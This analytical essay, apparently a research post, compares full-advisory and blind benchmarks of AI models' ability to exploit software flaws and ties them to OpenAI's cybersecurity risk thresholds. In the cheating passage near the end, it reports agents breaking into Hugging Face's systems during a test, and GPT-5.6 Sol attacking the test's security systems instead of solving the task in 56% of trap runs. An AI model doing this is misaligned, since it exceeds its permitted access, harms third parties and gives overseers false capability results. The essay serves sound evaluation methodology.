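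| Test | What the agent learns about the flaw | Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, 41 bugs | A short description, the patch and the code history up to the fix | Full-advisory, plus the patch | 100% | Charted only |
| ExploitGym, 869 tasks | A description and a working PoC | Full-advisory, plus the PoC | Charted only | Charted only |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | Nothing, but it has the source code | Blind | 45.5% | 4.5% |
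| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | Nothing beyond a security goal | Blind | 38% | 15% |

A fifth test, SEC-bench Pro, is hard to classify. OpenAI presents it as a test of vulnerability discovery, and Lee and colleagues, who built it, criticise other benchmarks for revealing too much. But they also write that each task comes with "specific instructions for triggering" the bug, so a score on it shouldn't be labelled blind without checking the prompt.

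The agent could have earned its perfect score on ExploitBench without succeeding on every attempt. It had five attempts at each bug, and taking full control of the program once earned all the credit for that bug. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would get 100% on the whole set about two times in three.

OpenAI also warns that Astra's memory of known bugs may have inflated its score. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but couldn't exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 bug from 2024, exploited that instead and got full credit.

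To reduce this problem, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second, more recent set of 20 serious V8 bugs, all made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, although OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart. Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. An agent can therefore find true zero-days in a described test, and its score may include some credit for finding them.

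### What other testers use

Anthropic's system cards also report tests on published bugs. Wang and colleagues list them, along with the cards for the Chinese models Kimi and GLM, among the documents that report CyberGym results. The benchmark's main task, level 1, supplies a description of the bug, so a CyberGym score reported without a level is probably a full-advisory score. Comparing it with a blind score requires confirming the level first.

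Anthropic has a blind test as well, the one with about 7,000 entry points that Carlini and colleagues described.

The official total from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge combines results from full scans, which were close to blind, and delta scans, so it doesn't measure performance in either condition alone.

Even within the full-advisory condition, one model's scores can be far apart. According to the newsletter CyberMaterial, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 85.6% on CyberGym and 39.5% on ExploitGym. In ExploitGym, the agent gets more information, because it starts with an input that already triggers the bug. But it has to take control of the target, while in CyberGym it only has to cause the right crash. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent had to achieve as well as what it was told.

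### How OpenAI words its High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI gives two ways a model could do this. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

| Level | What would qualify a model | Which information conditions bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | All of them, because an attacker can use known or unknown flaws |
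| High | Automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Mainly blind, because the wording includes discovery |
| Critical | Developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention | Blind, on current software with its normal protections |
| Critical | Planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Blind, in a test of the whole attack |

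Hardened software has extra protections that make a flaw difficult to use even after someone has found it.

The last row doesn't require an unknown flaw, since a new strategy might combine several old flaws with a stolen password. But the agent gets only a goal, so a test that gives it an advisory would remove part of the work the level describes.

### What a described-bug score says about unknown bugs

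Two agents with the same full-advisory score can differ greatly at finding bugs. For example, both might exploit 90% of the bugs described to them, while one finds a usable bug in 5% of targets and the other in 70%. If they also exploit 90% of the bugs they find themselves, they would score about 4.5% and 63% when given no description.

A high score on the described tests can't show that a model has reached the first Critical condition, because those tests don't measure whether the model can find flaws. But it does remove one reason for thinking the model is safe. If OpenAI had argued that its models could find flaws but not turn them into attacks, the ExploitBench result would have refuted that argument for V8.

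A low score on described bugs is more reassuring, because a model that can't exploit bugs after reading about them is unlikely to exploit many that it has to find first. But an agent free to search can pick an easier bug than the ones in the test. Astra, for example, failed on the 2023 V8 bug but took control through another one.

How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. It initially applied the same reasoning to Astra, announcing that preliminary results were too strong to rule out Critical. Scores from tests that describe the flaw to the model can support that kind of decision. To conclude that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI needed evidence that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws with little help.

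Scores on either kind of test can also come from cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a trap from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, giving agents a way to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. An agent that gets its result from the testing system hasn't shown that it can exploit the bug, however much the testers told it. For the Astra results, OpenAI kept ExploitGym offline throughout and had a separate agent check that each attack used the intended flaw.

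### Has the fall from 87% to 7% persisted?

Vulnerability descriptions added 80 percentage points to an agent's score in April 2024, but they now add far less, at least for strong agents on ordinary web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench without descriptions. OpenAI gives no score with descriptions, but they could have added at most 10 points.

This is partly a ceiling effect, because the CVE-Bench vulnerabilities had become easy.

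Liang and colleagues provide the better comparison because they tested one system, built on a 2025 model, on the same bugs in both conditions. It scored 88.0% with full details and 59.3% without them. That gap is still substantial, but the details multiplied the score by only about 1.5, compared with 13 in April 2024.

OpenAI saw a similar change in its tests on simulated networks. In one scenario, the agent has to realise that a server is running a modified program, find a copy and work out how to attack it. Earlier models solved this only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without that help. In another scenario, OpenAI had expected the agent to look up a 2025 vulnerability online, but GPT-5.3-Codex found and exploited the flaw without web access, by probing the service. The model may have remembered something about that vulnerability,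 so the first scenario is stronger evidence.

These results fit a pattern in which, as agents improve, a description stops making much difference on bugs that are easy to find and matters mainly on harder ones. Astra's scores above don't show how much a description helps a model like it. The 54.5-point difference between its 100% on ExploitBench and its 45.5% on Sandbox Bench isn't a measure of this, because the two tests use different software, goals and scoring.

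OpenAI could make a proper comparison by running Astra on the 20 recent V8 bugs again, with the same tools and number of attempts but without the description, the patch or the history that contains the fix. The grader would need to record which flaw each attack used, because Astra has already found other flaws in the same engine.

### Unknown flaws found by Mythos Preview and Astra

The most direct evidence about the Critical level comes from searches of current software, in which the agents had different amounts of help and very different budgets.

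| Search | What the agent had | Attempts | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | The code and one file to focus on | About 1,000 runs | Designed the file-by-file search | A 27-year-old flaw |
| GPT-6 Astra, a browser | A goal, source code, builds, standard tools and the web | Not stated | Supervised, and asked for a second version of the attack | A working attack after 29 hours, and one on the official release after 12 more |
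| GPT-6 Astra, an operating system | The same | Not stated | Supervised | A working attack within 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sandbox Bench | Source code and a test environment | 22 targets, with attempts per target not stated | Set up the targets | 10 targets exploited |

Anthropic's instructions to Mythos Preview amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. An outside summary of the model's system card, *Section 3*, also describes "minimal human steering". But people chose the project and built the process that sent an agent to each file. This human direction matters because smaller models could describe some of the same flaws once testers had shown them the right function.

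A count of successful exploits can also overstate how many flaws a model has found. In another Anthropic test, agents started from known crashes, and Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In almost every successful run, it picked the same two bugs as the best candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better when Anthropic removed those two bugs, apparently because it had kept choosing them and failing to exploit them.

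OpenAI tried to keep human expertise out of Astra's browser and operating-system tests. Its experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of the problem, and could search the web. A web search reveals less here than in a test on old bugs, because an unknown flaw has no advisory. Astra could still have found techniques and reports of similar flaws.

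The experts did affect the browser test in one way. After Astra's first success, they worked out that its target lacked some of the protections in the official release that the public uses, and they asked it to adapt the attack to that release. This gave Astra a corrected goal but no research ideas. Without the experts' check, the first result might have passed for a success against the real product.

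OpenAI reports two Astra successes in the system card but no success rate. It says it ran "several" long evaluations on targets "including" the browser and the operating system, but doesn't say how many targets it tried in total, how many runs it made on each or how many failed.

Astra exploited 10 of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench (45.5%): four of five runtimes (programs that run other programs' code), five of 14 programs that read files, and one of three programs that filter outgoing traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only one. If the models were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance no more than about once in 85 tries. The 45.5% may understate Astra's skill because some of the other 12 targets may have no exploitable flaw.

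For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran the model on the FrontierCyber challenges. The model attacked current software and devices with no planted flaws and no intended route. It solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), some of them by finding unknown flaws in a database system, a browser engine and a phone. Some of the challenges can be solved with known flaws, so this blind score is not a rate of zero-day discovery.

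FrontierCyber scores are also hard to compare over time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, but Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15%, in the version used to test Astra. The difficulty labels don't help much either, because they are predictions and evidently predicted Sol's results poorly. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones.

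The two testers' findings support different conclusions about the Critical level. OpenAI reports successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. In Irregular's browser case, one of the main protections was switched off. OpenAI's longer runs and dozens of subagents may explain the difference, or the two testers may mean different things by "hardened".

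The first Critical condition also requires exploits for "many" systems, and OpenAI describes only two in its expert-led tests. The ten Sandbox Bench successes add some breadth, but OpenAI says those programs are only a first layer of defence, with stronger barriers around them. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable as a cautious reading of all this evidence. It would be better supported if OpenAI listed every hardened target that Astra attempted and the result for each.

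### Why testers still need both

Tests that describe the bug to the agent take so little computing time that a developer can run them on every new version of a model, and on enough bugs to detect a modest change. García-Carrasco and colleagues completed 360 CyberGym runs with small models in roughly 100 hours of computing, or about 17 minutes per run. Astra's attack on the official browser release took 41 hours, with up to 64 subagents.

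They are also easier to grade, because the testers know which flaw they are looking for and have a fixed version to compare against. Even so, OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader couldn't reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, and added another agent to investigate. In a blind search of current software, the testers would have to identify which undocumented flaw an attack had used.

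Tests that give the agent a description of the vulnerability also resemble a common kind of attack, on systems whose owners haven't installed an update. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. An agent that does this in minutes leaves owners less time to update, even if it can't find new flaws.

The main argument for blind tests is that the agent has to find the vulnerability itself. Blind tests also tend to leave more room for improvement. Astra has reached 100% on ExploitBench, but 62% of FrontierCyber and 12 of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets remain unsolved. Withholding the description doesn't guarantee that room, since OpenAI ran CVE-Bench blind and still retired it. A blind test stays difficult for longer when its targets are current software, because developers keep fixing old flaws and the testers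 can replace the programs.

However, outsiders can't check the results for some time, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the browser, the operating system and the Sandbox Bench programs while their developers work on fixes. By contrast, anyone can look up the 41 bugs in ExploitBench, run another model on them and see whether it does as well.
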